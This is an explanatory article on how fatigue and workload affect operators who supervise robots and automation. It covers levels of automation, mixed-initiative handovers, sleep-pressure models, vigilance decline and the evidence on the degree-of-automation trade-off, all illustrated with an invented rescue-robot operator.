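# Human fatigue, workload and mixed-initiative control in human–AI teams

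## What are fatigue, workload and mixed-initiative control?

People who work with robots, autopilots, industrial control systems or AI agents divide their jobs with machines that can do part of the work alone, and the division can change while the work goes on. In mixed-initiative control, either the person or the machine may start such a change. How well this works depends partly on the person's condition, because someone who is tired, overloaded or bored watches, decides and takes over differently from someone who is fresh and suitably busy. Fatigue and mental workload are the two main terms for that condition. The subject belongs to human factors, the study of how people perform with the equipment and procedures around them, and much of its vocabulary comes from cockpits, control rooms and remotely operated vehicles. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation authority's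 design standard, defines automation as a device's independent performance of a function that a person used to carry out.

An invented example can illustrate most of the other terms. An apartment block has collapsed. At four in the morning, an operator in a van at the edge of the site is fifteen hours into her shift. She has four small tracked robots in the rubble, each on a cable. They can drive themselves short distances and mark shapes on the video that might be people. She decides where they look, watches all four video feeds, and drives a robot herself when it gets stuck. These conditions are fairly realistic. Jiang and Arkin note in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction* that the first 48 hours are crucial for finding victims, and that rescuers often go days without sleep in that time and make more errors with their robots as a result.

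### Tired, overloaded, or both

Fatigue is a reduced capacity or willingness to perform, caused by lost sleep, the time of day or prolonged work. All three affect the operator, who has been awake since six the previous morning, would normally be asleep at this hour and has been working since one in the afternoon. Only the time of day affects a colleague who slept all day and started work at midnight. Because fatigue can reduce willingness as well as capacity, the operator may still be able to check a doubtful shape on the video properly but not do it.

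Active fatigue comes from sustained high demand, such as a night spent freeing one jammed robot after another. Passive fatigue comes from long monitoring with little to do, such as watching rubble for hours while the robots creep along without trouble. An operator might describe herself as tired in either case, but reducing her workload is an obvious remedy for active fatigue and may not help with passive fatigue.

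Mental workload is the demands of a task relative to the person's capacity to meet them, though nobody measures the two in common units. Supervising four robots may be easy for an operator at two in the afternoon and hard at four in the morning, with nothing changed on the screens, because fatigue has reduced her capacity. A task can also demand too little of a person, which is called underload. Designers can cause it by accident. PIARC's *Automation and Human Factors*, a guide from the World Road Association, warns against automating so much that the user becomes bored.

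Fatigue and workload are different. Suppose a relief operator arrives after a full night's sleep, and within ten minutes two robots jam, a third marks a possible survivor, and the site commander radios to ask for a position. He is rested but overloaded, while the woman he replaced was exhausted an hour earlier and had almost nothing to do.

The usual way to measure workload is to ask. NASA-TLX, the NASA Task Load Index, is a questionnaire in which people rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. On the performance scale a high rating means that the person thinks they did badly, so that high numbers point to high workload throughout. The overall score is a weighted average. In the standard procedure the person goes through all fifteen pairs of scales and picks, from each pair, the one that contributed more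 to the workload of this task. The number of times they pick a scale is its weight. With ratings *r* from 0 to 100 and weights *w*:

score = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15

Suppose that after his bad ten minutes the relief operator rates the scales, in the order above, at 85, 10, 90, 50, 80 and 55, and picks them 4, 0, 5, 2, 3 and 1 times. His score is 1185/15, or 79. Physical demand adds nothing to the sum because he never picked it.

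None of the six NASA-TLX scales measures sleepiness. A drowsy person watching a quiet screen can truthfully report a low workload, so a low score doesn't show that someone is fit for duty. Researchers who want to measure both workload and sleepiness therefore use separate instruments. In *Towards Mixed-Initiative Human–Robot Interaction*, Chanel, Roy and colleagues (2020) had people fight virtual fires together with a robot. Participants completed NASA-TLX after every mission and the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, a single nine-grade rating, before the first mission and after the last.

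### Supervising instead of steering

When the operator drives a robot with a joystick from the van, she is teleoperating it, and the robot stops being useful almost as soon as she looks away. Most of the time, though, she uses supervisory control, which means she gives a robot a goal, monitors it and intervenes when it goes wrong, without steering it continuously. This makes it conceivable for one person to run four robots. It also changes the skills she needs, because she now spends her time planning and noticing problems instead of steering.

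The operator needs situation awareness to step in usefully, which means knowing what is happening in a task, what it means and what will happen next. For example, she needs to know that robot three has stopped moving forward, that more power won't help because its tracks are slipping on a wet slab, and that in a minute or so it will slide sideways into a gap. If she only glanced at a speed reading of zero, she could make the mistake of adding power. Being at a distance makes situation awareness harder, because everything she knows about the slab comes through a camera and a cable.

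### How much the machine does

Systems can be automated to different degrees, and the best-known scale for this goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control undersea vehicles and their manipulators from a distance. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) gives the ten levels in a simplified form that Sheridan published later. The levels are illustrated below with the operator's choice of which gap in the rubble a robot should enter next.

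| Level | What the computer does | In the rubble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The operator finds and picks a gap herself |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen shows every gap within reach |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It shows the three most promising |
| 4 | Suggests one | It shows one |
| 5 | Acts on the suggestion if the person approves | The robot goes in once she presses a key |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | The robot goes in after ten seconds unless she stops it |
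| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The robot goes in and a message appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | She learns of it if she looks it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if the computer so decides | She learns of it if the software rates it worth a message |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | She has no part in it |

Inagaki places the boundary of human authority between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5 the person has the final say, and from level 6 upward the design departs from the principle that they should. This matters for a tired operator because if she nods off and doesn't respond, the robot waits at level 5 but goes in at level 6.

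A single scale works poorly, though, if the robots are very good at picking shapes out of dusty video but have no say in where to drive. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action, and let each of these four stages have its own level of automation. They also insisted that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them.

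Inagaki's aviation examples show how widely the level of automation can differ between stages. If sensors detect an engine fire during take-off, the system may delay the warning bell until the aircraft reaches a set height, such as 400 feet. This is a high level of automation in acquiring information, since the machine controls what the crew hears and when. The collision-avoidance system on airliners selects a manoeuvre and announces it ("climb"), which Inagaki rates as level 4 for the decision. The system cannot move the aircraft, so the pilot carries out the climb.

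The degree of automation follows from this. It is how much of the sensing, analysis, deciding and acting the machine does, taken together. If a designer raises the level at one stage and leaves the other three alone, the degree goes up. If one system has the higher level of analysis and another the higher level of action, the comparison has no answer until somebody says how much each stage should count. (The ten levels also fit some stages better than others. Their wording is about choosing and acting, and one has to stretch it to cover a camera.)

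### Who holds control, and who may change it

Levels and stages describe a system at one moment. The operator's night has many moments, and at some of them control moves.

In shared control, the person and the machine act on the same task at the same time, and their commands are combined. Inagaki separates three forms, with examples from cars. In extension, one party adds to what the other can do, as when power steering adds force to the driver's hands. In relief, the machine lightens the person's burden, as when a lane-keeping system adds a little steering torque. In partitioning, the two split the function, as when the driver steers and the computer holds the speed. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) describes two versions for robots. One is safeguarding, which leaves the human a great deal of authority. The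 other blends the operator's instructions with the robot's own assessment of its surroundings. The operator and robot share control when, for example, the operator pushes the joystick toward a wall and the robot bends its path to miss it.

In traded control, the human and the automation take turns controlling a task. According to Inagaki, airline pilots trade control with the automation on most flights. They control both the lateral and the vertical path at take-off, may give the vertical path to the automation during the climb, often hand over both during the cruise, and may take either back during the descent.

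The older approach was to fix the division of work between people and machines at the design stage. Fitts's list of 1951 set out what each did better, and designers could assign functions accordingly. Inagaki objects that such an advantage may not last through a shift, because operators who tire after long hours or run short of time may no longer be suited to a function they handled well at the start. Designers therefore also have to decide when control of a function should move between person and machine.

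Three terms describe who may start the change. Under adjustable autonomy, only the person may change how much the machine does. The operator can switch robot three to self-driving or take back control. Under adaptive automation, the machine changes how much it does in response to the task or the person's state. For example, the software might detect that the operator has touched nothing for five minutes while the robot slides, and take over the steering. Under mixed-initiative control, either the person or the machine may start the change.

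Not all writers keep to these distinctions. Inagaki calls a scheme adaptive if control shifts according to a criterion of safety, performance or workload, and treats who decides on the shift as a separate question. His criterion excludes shifts that are merely forced by circumstances. In one of his examples, a strong wind forces a crew to use a runway without equipment for automatic landing, so they must fly the approach by hand, over mountains and short of time. Control shifts to the crew, but not because they are better placed to have it. *Human automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) connects the history of adaptive automation with work on classifying the operator's state. A machine needs some way of detecting that a person is tired before it can respond to their fatigue.

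### What, when and how

"Mixed initiative" began as a term for conversation. Jiang and Arkin trace it to Carbonell, who used it in 1970 to describe a teaching program that held a dialogue with students, and they say it reached robotics in 1997. Roboticists then used it loosely, often for systems in which the human could interrupt the robot but not the reverse. Jiang and Arkin define an initiative as any element of a mission that somebody can control, from the motors up to the goals, and they call it mixed only if each team member has the authority to step in and seize it. Their definition excludes those one-way systems, as well as robots that can only put a request on the operator's screen.

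They sort systems by three questions. The first is which phases of a mission both the person and the robot may seize. A mission has three phases: setting goals, planning, and execution. The span of mixed initiative is the number of phases that both may seize. A team with a span of zero is disjoint, one is slightly joint, two is mostly joint, and three is significantly joint. The operator sets goals, plans routes and can take over the driving, while a robot may seize only the driving, so her team has a span of one. If the robots could never take over the driving from her, the span would be zero.

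A robot's decision to step in can be reactive, deliberative or a hybrid of the two. A reactive system responds directly to an event, such as a laser reading that shows a wall, without any model of the situation. It is fast but misses anything its sensors do not register as an event. A deliberative system weighs the costs and benefits of stepping in, using what it can infer about the task, the surroundings and the operator. Gradual drowsiness calls for this kind of reasoning because no single reading marks when it becomes a problem.

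The human and the robot can coordinate a handover of control explicitly, with a warning or a request, or implicitly, by anticipating each other. Implicit coordination works only if both have an accurate shared picture of the situation and of who is doing what, which an operator who has just looked up from another screen lacks. Adaptive coordination switches between the two to suit the circumstances. In some systems there is no coordination, and the robot takes control without notice. Jiang and Arkin treat handovers as a weak point in any team, and cite a Florida hospital where miscommunication during a patient handover led to the amputation of the wrong leg. In one design they survey, the robot says that it is taking over and the human can veto it, which corresponds to level 6 on the ten-level scale.

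When they applied the scheme to existing work, they found that many systems described by their builders as mixed-initiative were disjoint. In most of the others, the human and the robot had one element in common, typically the robot's motion, and most had no coordination of the handover. Readers who see the label in an older robotics paper should check whether the robot could take over anything from the human.

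### Bainbridge's ironies

All these schemes assume that a person who gets control back can use it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave the first full explanation of why that assumption is doubtful, writing mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that designers who regard operators as unreliable try to remove them, but leave them the tasks the designers cannot work out how to automate. The operator's job becomes an arbitrary collection of leftovers, the most important of which are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

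Taking over requires skills that automation stops people from practising. Bainbridge points out that an experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so a veteran who has only watched for a long time may be a novice again, and cannot easily tell whether a strange response comes from a fault in the plant or their own clumsiness. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people build it by using it and seeing whether their ideas worked. Operators also need to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge writes that manual operators may come in a quarter to half an hour before they take over to build up this picture, but in an emergency there isn't time. These problems arise just when something has gone wrong and the process needs a more skilled and less busy operator than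 usual.

Monitoring an automated system is hard because people are poor at sustaining attention to a display on which almost nothing happens. They need an alarm to alert them to problems, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write numbers down without taking them in. Bainbridge's deeper objection would hold even for a perfectly attentive operator. If the company installed the computer because it decides faster and on more information than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and it is unclear how reliable that judgement is if human judgement was not good enough for the task in the first place.

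A rested operator has the same stale skills and the same dull screen, and fatigue adds to these problems. This is an argument, however, and the size of each effect has to be measured. Bainbridge suggested a short spell of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. She also suggested automatic shutdown where shutdown is simple and cheap, and automatic systems that fail obviously, since a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. She did not conclude that plants should return to manual control. Nearly thirty years later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three technology-dependent domains to identify where the ironies persisted.

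Bainbridge tentatively called it the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Frequent alarms at least keep people in practice. An operator whose robots jam every twenty minutes stays good at freeing them. With more reliable robots, she might face her first serious jam in months at four in the morning, in the fifteenth hour of a shift.

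## How does fatigue change what a person can do?

By four in the morning, the operator in the van has been awake for 22 hours and has spent much of the night looking at rubble. Sleep researchers can roughly estimate the effects of the lost sleep and the time of day. The effect of looking at rubble for hours is covered in a separate literature, where researchers agree less about the causes.

### Sleep pressure and the daily rhythm

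Most calculations of sleepiness start from the two-process model, which Alexander Borbély, a sleep researcher in Zurich, published in 1982. Process S is a pressure to sleep that rises while a person is awake and falls during sleep. Process C is a daily rhythm set by the body's internal clock, whether or not the person has slept. The evidence for S came from slow waves in the brain's electrical activity, which are strongest early in the night and then decline. Borbély (2022), in *The two‐process model of sleep regulation*, recalls that his group kept people awake for 40.5 hours and found that the decline followed an exponential curve with the same time constant in ordinary sleep and in recovery sleep. The rising curve for waking hours was at first an assumption. In 1984 Serge Daan, Domien Beersma and Borbély published a fuller mathematical version with two thresholds. People fall asleep when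 the pressure rises to the upper threshold and wake when it falls to the lower one, and both thresholds move up and down with the daily rhythm.

Skeldon and Dijk (2025), in *The complexity and commonness of the two-process model of sleep regulation*, give the equations in a scaled form in which the pressure *H* lies between 0 and 1. After *t* hours awake, for someone who woke with pressure *H*₀,

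*H* = 1 − (1 − *H*₀) e^(−*t*/18.2)

and after *t* hours asleep, for someone who fell asleep at *H*₀,

*H* = *H*₀ e^(−*t*/4.2)

The upper threshold is 0.67 + 0.12*C* and the lower one is 0.17 + 0.12*C*, where *C* is a wave that swings between 1 and −1 once a day. The constants 18.2 and 4.2 are the hours sleep pressure takes to move about 63% of the way to its limit during waking and sleep, respectively, so sleep clears the pressure much faster than waking builds it.

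Suppose a watchkeeper woke at 07:00 and is on watch at 03:00, 20 hours later. Let her start the day at 0.17, the average of the lower threshold. Then

*H* = 1 − 0.83 × e^(−20/18.2) = 1 − 0.83 × 0.333 = 0.72

The starting value matters little by this stage, since a start at 0.05 would give 0.68. How hard 0.72 is to bear at that hour depends on how it compares with the upper threshold. The table shows this comparison for the whole day and the day after, assuming that *C* is a simple cosine with its low point at 06:00, roughly where Skeldon and Dijk place it for young adults.

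| Time | Hours awake | Sleep pressure | Upper threshold | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:00 | 8 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 19:00 | 12 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| 23:00 | 16 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 03:00 | 20 | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.14 |
| 07:00 | 24 | 0.78 | 0.55 | −0.22 |
| 15:00 | 32 | 0.86 | 0.75 | −0.10 |

Her sleep pressure crosses the threshold at about midnight. It rises only slightly between 23:00 and 03:00, and the margin changes mostly because the threshold drops. If she stays up all night, the following afternoon is easier than the small hours were, even though her pressure is higher. The daily rhythm also affects people who have slept. A colleague who got up at 19:00 has a pressure of only 0.47 at 03:00, the same as hers at 15:00, but his margin is 0.12, compared with her 0.29. By the same calculation, the operator in the van has a pressure of 0.75, above the threshold of 0.57.

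People can stay awake above the threshold, but Skeldon and Dijk say this takes "wake effort", an extra drive that raises the threshold. According to Borbély, lying down, warmth, darkness and a lack of company lower it. Someone alone in a heated van at night faces most of these conditions.

This kind of modelling is useful for comparing one hour or schedule with another, but it doesn't measure any individual person. Skeldon and Dijk point out that nobody has found anything in the body that corresponds to the height of the thresholds, which the modellers chose to reproduce human sleep patterns. *Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment* traces the two time constants to an experiment with eight healthy people. A related model of the brain's sleep switch uses a constant of about 45 hours and still produces similar sleep. Skeldon and Dijk think longer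 constants may suit performance calculations better.

### What the rostering models add

Airlines, railways and armed forces want to know how well somebody will work on a given duty, rather than when they would fall asleep if left alone. According to Skeldon and Dijk, all current models for managing fatigue risk are based to some extent on sleep pressure and the daily rhythm. SAFTE (Sleep, Activity, Fatigue, and Task Effectiveness), which came out of US military research, represents sleep as a reservoir that drains while a person is awake and refills while they sleep. It combines the reservoir's level with the daily rhythm to predict effectiveness as a percentage, so a planner can enter a roster and look for duties where predicted effectiveness falls.

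SAFTE also includes sleep inertia, the grogginess just after waking, which the original two-process model lacks. The model in *Validating and Extending the Three Process Model of Alertness in Airline Operations* includes it too, and in that model alertness decays over the waking day with a time constant of about 28 hours.

The addition matters for anyone who naps on duty. By the equations above, a two-hour nap at 03:00 would take the watchkeeper from 0.72 to 0.45, about where she stood after seven and a half hours awake. Van Dongen and Dinges (2005), in *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance*, describe an experiment in which 13 young men stayed awake for 88 hours except for a two-hour nap every twelve hours. The naps removed much of the impairment seen in men who did not nap, but they left the nappers impaired immediately after waking. This impairment was worst at night and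 grew as the sleep loss mounted. Someone who wakes to an alarm and has to take over a machine within a minute must therefore do so when the after-effects of the nap are strongest.

### Short nights and a simple test

The standard measure of these effects is the psychomotor vigilance task, or PVT. For ten minutes, the person presses a button as soon as each signal appears. The main score is the number of lapses, which are responses that take half a second or longer. The task takes almost no skill, so people do not get noticeably better at it with practice.

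Van Dongen and Dinges report on 13 other young men who stayed awake for the whole 88 hours without naps and took the test every two hours. Lapses rose with each day awake and were always more frequent at night than during the day, as expected from the table above. The men's fastest responses also slowed, so they were impaired even between lapses. After two nights with seven hours in bed, they were almost back to normal.

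Few people at work stay up for 88 hours, but many sleep six hours a night for weeks. Van Dongen, Dinges and their colleagues tested the effects of short sleep in a laboratory experiment published in 2003. For 14 days, 13 healthy adults had four hours in bed per night, 13 had six, and a control group had eight. The published curves include eight people from the control group. Lapses stayed rare in the control group but increased day after day in the other two. By the end, lapses in the four-hour group were close to the daytime level of the men who had missed three whole nights.

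Process S alone cannot produce this result. With the constants above, and counting all time in bed as sleep, someone who changes from eight hours to four would have a pressure of 0.70 at the first late bedtime and 0.76 at the second, after which it would level off at 0.765. It levels off within days because higher pressure falls faster during sleep. Lapses did not level off over the two weeks. The researchers found that they rose almost in a straight line with the total time people had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. Four hours in bed leaves an excess of a little over four hours a day, or nearly 60 hours in a fortnight. Other modellers proposed that short sleep slowly changes a person's sensitivity to sleep loss, and in 2005 Van Dongen and Dinges considered it an open question which of the two ideas was right.

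The participants largely failed to notice this. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose sharply after the first short nights and only slightly after that, and the ratings did not reliably distinguish the four-hour group from the six-hour group. A supervisor who asks "are you all right to carry on?" relies on the same kind of self-rating. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem in 36 US service members who searched sonar images for threats during more than 24 hours awake. With software marking likely targets, their detection stayed steady across the sessions, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. In real missions, that confidence helps determine which vehicles or crews go to check the object.

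Other laboratories have found that the effects of short sleep accumulate. In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), lapses climbed steadily for a week in the 18 volunteers who had three hours in bed. *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* compares 5 hours with 6.5. Lapses grew at the same rate in both groups during the first week. In the second week, the rate more than doubled in the 5-hour group but hardly changed in the 6.5-hour group, so a one-week trial of a roster could miss the difference.

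Recovery takes longer after many short nights than after one long spell awake. Two nights of eight hours did not seem to return the 2003 groups fully to normal, although Van Dongen and Dinges caution that a few especially vulnerable people may account for the remaining lapses. In *Neurobehavioral Dynamics Following Chronic Sleep Restriction*, Banks, Van Dongen and colleagues gave 142 adults five nights of four hours and then one recovery night of zero to ten hours in bed, while 17 controls had ten hours every night. They concluded that full recovery may need a night longer than ten hours, or several nights.

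Two further findings make sleep loss hard to spot at work. First, the four-hour group in the 2003 experiment got no worse at an adding and subtracting task over the fortnight. Their loss showed only in comparison with the control group, which improved steadily with practice, and workplaces rarely have such a comparison. Second, people differ a great deal. Van Dongen and Dinges describe 19 adults who stayed awake for 36 hours on two occasions, weeks apart. Some barely lapsed and others lapsed constantly, but each person performed much the same both times. These stable differences between people explained 67.5% of the variation in the scores. Performance while rested predicted less than a quarter of the variation between people once they were short of sleep. The people who held up best on the PVT did not necessarily hold up best on other tasks, such as tests of working memory.

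### The comparison with alcohol

Two research groups have compared impairment from fatigue with impairment from alcohol, which already has a legal limit for drivers. Dawson and Reid (1997), in *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, equated the two and concluded that moderate fatigue impairs people more than the legally proscribed level of alcohol. *Fatigue*, a commentary in an occupational-medicine journal, describes a separate comparison in which the same people took the same tests under both conditions. After 17 to 19 hours without sleep, they performed as they did with 0.05% alcohol in the blood, or worse. After more hours awake, their scores fell to those they had at 0.1%.

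By that standard, the watchkeeper passed the 0.05% mark before her 03:00 watch. But the participants all got up at about six, so they reached 17 to 19 hours awake between 23:00 and 01:00. The figure therefore combines the effects of long wakefulness and the start of the night, and someone who has been awake for 17 hours by mid-afternoon might do better. The equivalence is also only between test scores, so it does not establish that a tired supervisor and a drunk one make the same mistakes.

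### Time on task

Even a well-rested person can get worse at detecting rare signals as a watch goes on. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments that imitated a radar watch. People watched a pointer move in steps around a blank clock face and reported the rare occasions when it jumped a double step. Detection fell markedly within the first 30 minutes, according to *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026). Many later experiments have found the same decline, called the vigilance decrement. Researchers still disagree about why it happens.

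One explanation for the decline in detection is that sustained attention is hard work and uses up limited mental resources. If so, detection should decline faster with more demanding displays, and people should find the watch stressful. Another explanation is that monotony lowers arousal, the body's general level of activation. If so, bodily signs such as heart rate should fall along with detection, and a noise or a walk should help.

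In contrast to the resource account, the mind-wandering explanation is that the watch demands too little attention, so the person's mind goes elsewhere. If so, attention should lapse most on quiet watches and return whenever the person has to act. The newest of the four explanations is that watching the screen means giving up other uses of attention, which become more attractive the longer nothing happens. On this view, the person could still do the task but is less and less willing to. Higher stakes should slow the decline, and a phone on the desk should speed it up.

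Some findings help distinguish these explanations, but none is decisive. People report that vigilance tasks are stressful and tiring, which fits depleted resources better than absent-mindedness. The cost account can also explain this if the feeling of effort is how people experience the pull of other things. Signals in the PVT come constantly, yet lapses build up within a single session, and a 20-minute test produces far more than twice as many lapses as a 10-minute one. A shortage of signals therefore cannot be the whole cause. Van Dongen and Dinges observed this pattern in people short of sleep, which also suggests that sleep loss and time on task worsen each other's effects.

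Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to distinguish disengagement from declining vigilance. Twelve people supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged whether each significant change it made followed a rule. The wait between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds, with short waits the most common. This kept the chance of a change at any given moment roughly constant, so people could not respond faster after a long wait just because they expected a change. They responded more slowly when the task had required less of them. Their eye movements also differed between long waits and late stages of the session, which suggests that disengagement and declining vigilance are separate states.

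These results favour mind-wandering or the cost account over depletion, since a longer wait is less demanding. But the sample was small, and the analysis left out changes that participants did not respond to, which matter most on a real watch. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether resources run down over a whole shift.

Aich and colleagues measured 38 air traffic controllers before and after their shifts. Bodily signs of arousal declined, but the group's PVT scores did not. On a simple arousal account, both should have fallen together. The decline in arousal was not statistically significant, and the researchers treat it as pilot evidence. The controllers also had to stop working to take the test. If their attention had only drifted, changing tasks should have restored it, so a good score is weak evidence of how well they were watching traffic ten minutes earlier.

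Aich and colleagues suggest that the depletion explanation may apply to busy displays full of information, and the underload explanation to quiet sectors and night shifts. This seems the most reasonable reading for now. The cost account has the least direct support here, because none of these experiments varied what people stood to gain or what else they could have been doing. Smith and colleagues cite older evidence that sleep loss harms performance less on motivating, engaging tasks, but higher arousal would explain that equally well.

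### When there is almost never anything to find

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they are rested and have only just started. This low-prevalence effect appears mainly in visual search, where the picture stays in view and the searcher decides when to stop looking. Smith and colleagues describe sonar operators who can inspect an entire set of scans without finding a threat. Reviewing earlier search experiments, Smith and colleagues note that rarity makes people more likely to give up a search too early. When nearly every search finds nothing, a quick "nothing there" is nearly always right, and the searcher gets into the habit of stopping sooner.

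Rarity can also change how a searcher judges a shape they have seen. Suppose a certain kind of blur is ten times as likely to appear when there is a survivor as when there isn't. If half of all images contain a survivor, an image with the blur has a 91% chance of containing one. If only one image in a hundred does, the chance is about 9%. A person who has absorbed how rare survivors are will reasonably dismiss more blurs, and some of those will be people. The number of correct answers may even go up. But missing a survivor is far worse than taking an unnecessary second look, and habits formed over hundreds of empty images do not reflect that.

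The effect differs from the vigilance decrement in its timing. Mackworth's observers started well and got worse, whereas someone used to rare targets can miss one in the first minute of a shift. The two often occur together, because jobs with rare targets tend to involve long watches.

### Telling the four apart

Sleep loss, time on task, passive fatigue and the rarity of signals can each cause a person to miss a signal, but they have different signs and need different remedies.

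| Cause | How it shows in performance | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep loss | Lapses and slower responses, worst in the small hours and growing over days of short sleep, with little change in how sleepy the person feels | Sleep; a nap helps once the grogginess has passed, and weeks of short nights may take several full nights |
| Time on task | A good start followed by a decline, often within half an hour, and steeper in someone short of sleep | A break or a different task |
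| Passive fatigue | Slow responses after long stretches with nothing to do, and less looking around | More involvement in the task; a lighter load may make it worse |
| Rarity | Misses from the outset, even in a rested person, with searches that end too soon | More frequent targets, which may include planted ones with feedback |

Experiments directly support sleep as the remedy for sleep loss. The evidence for the remedy for passive fatigue is less direct and includes the finding that Ficarella's participants responded faster when the autopilot needed them often. Passive fatigue is also hard to separate from time on task, since a long, quiet watch produces both.

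If a relief operator who has slept takes over for the team at the collapsed building, he starts a fresh watch without the first operator's sleep loss. But as little happens on his screens as on hers, and survivors are just as rare. If she missed a survivor because nearly all the earlier shapes had been rubble, he may well miss the next one.

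## Does automation help a tired or overloaded operator?

The team at the collapsed building can give its robots more of the work, although survivors will still be rare. The robots' software already marks shapes that might be people. It could also choose which gaps to enter and drive the robots into them without the operator's approval. An operator in the fifteenth hour of a shift would then have less to do and fewer chances to make a mistake, as long as the software worked. If it failed, she would have to notice and take over a job she hadn't been doing.

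Researchers have studied for decades how automation affects the people who use it, but mostly without measuring how tired the operators were. There is therefore much less evidence on tired operators than on automation in general.

### The trade-off in 18 experiments

A higher degree of automation (DOA) is expected to improve people's performance and lighten their workload while the automation works, but to make their performance suffer more when it fails. Human-factors researchers call this trade-off, described by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

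Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis used ranks. The analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, then by how well people did, counting differences that were not statistically significant as ties. Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 if they match completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. With three conditions there are three pairs to compare, so if two pairs are in the same order in both rankings and one is reversed, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

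| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Results of individual experiments as automation rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 | 12 better, 3 unchanged, 1 worse |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, most of the rest unchanged |
| Performance on a second task while the automation worked | 8 | 0.29 | 3 better, 5 unchanged |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 unchanged, 2 higher |
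| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 worse, 4 unchanged, 2 better |

The gain in routine performance is the best supported of these results. The fall in workload, which matters most to an overloaded operator, is one of the weakest and narrowly missed statistical significance. In two experiments workload rose sharply, which can happen because automation adds work, such as setting it up, checking it and working out what it is doing.

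The loss of situation awareness only just reached statistical significance. The analysts also counted some errors as signs of lost awareness, such as following wrong advice from the automation or failing to respond when it gave no warning. These errors are close to those used to measure failure performance, so the results give only limited support to the idea that people perform badly after a failure because they had lost track of the situation.

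The most widely used result is that the harm begins when automation goes beyond helping people understand the situation and also helps choose what to do. In six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the trade-off was much steeper, with a tau of 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. The proposed reason is that people who choose their own actions have to keep track of the situation, so they are better prepared when the automation stops. If this is right, the operator in the van would lose little by letting software mark shapes on the video, and much more by letting it choose the gaps.

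The −0.90 needs caution because it is based on only two of the six experiments. The published results give no value for return-to-manual performance in the other four. The boundary is a reasonable hypothesis with a plausible mechanism, but designers often treat it as better established than it is.

Ranks also don't show how large an effect is. A tau of −0.34 means that more automation tended to go with worse takeovers, but a takeover that is half a second slower and one that fails completely could get the same rank. The participants were students in all but four of the experiments. The meta-analysis didn't include measures of fatigue, so it can't show whether fatigue makes the trade-off better or worse.

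### A test with plant operators

Professional operators know their systems far better than students know a simulation they learned that morning, so they might keep track of events whatever the automation does. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) looked for the trade-off among expert operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant, which reproduces the control room and the plant's behaviour. Using software that guided them through the procedure, the crews tested the plant's pressure relief system by hand and with three degrees of automation.

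With a higher degree of automation, the crews performed no worse when something went wrong, and their situation awareness scores rose. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems". They had already expressed doubts in their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, which list a series of plant-simulator studies that began in 1997. The subtitle describes four studies as steps "on the road to disillusionment".

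Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. The most serious is that the plant study tested an equipment failure, while the lumberjack effect is about what happens when the automation itself breaks down or gives bad advice. In the study, a valve in the pressure relief system would not close, but the procedure software kept working. The equivalent in the rubble is a robot with a broken track, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns cases such as marking software missing a survivor. Good software may well help an operator deal with a broken track, and more of it may help more, but that would not show how she copes when the software is wrong.

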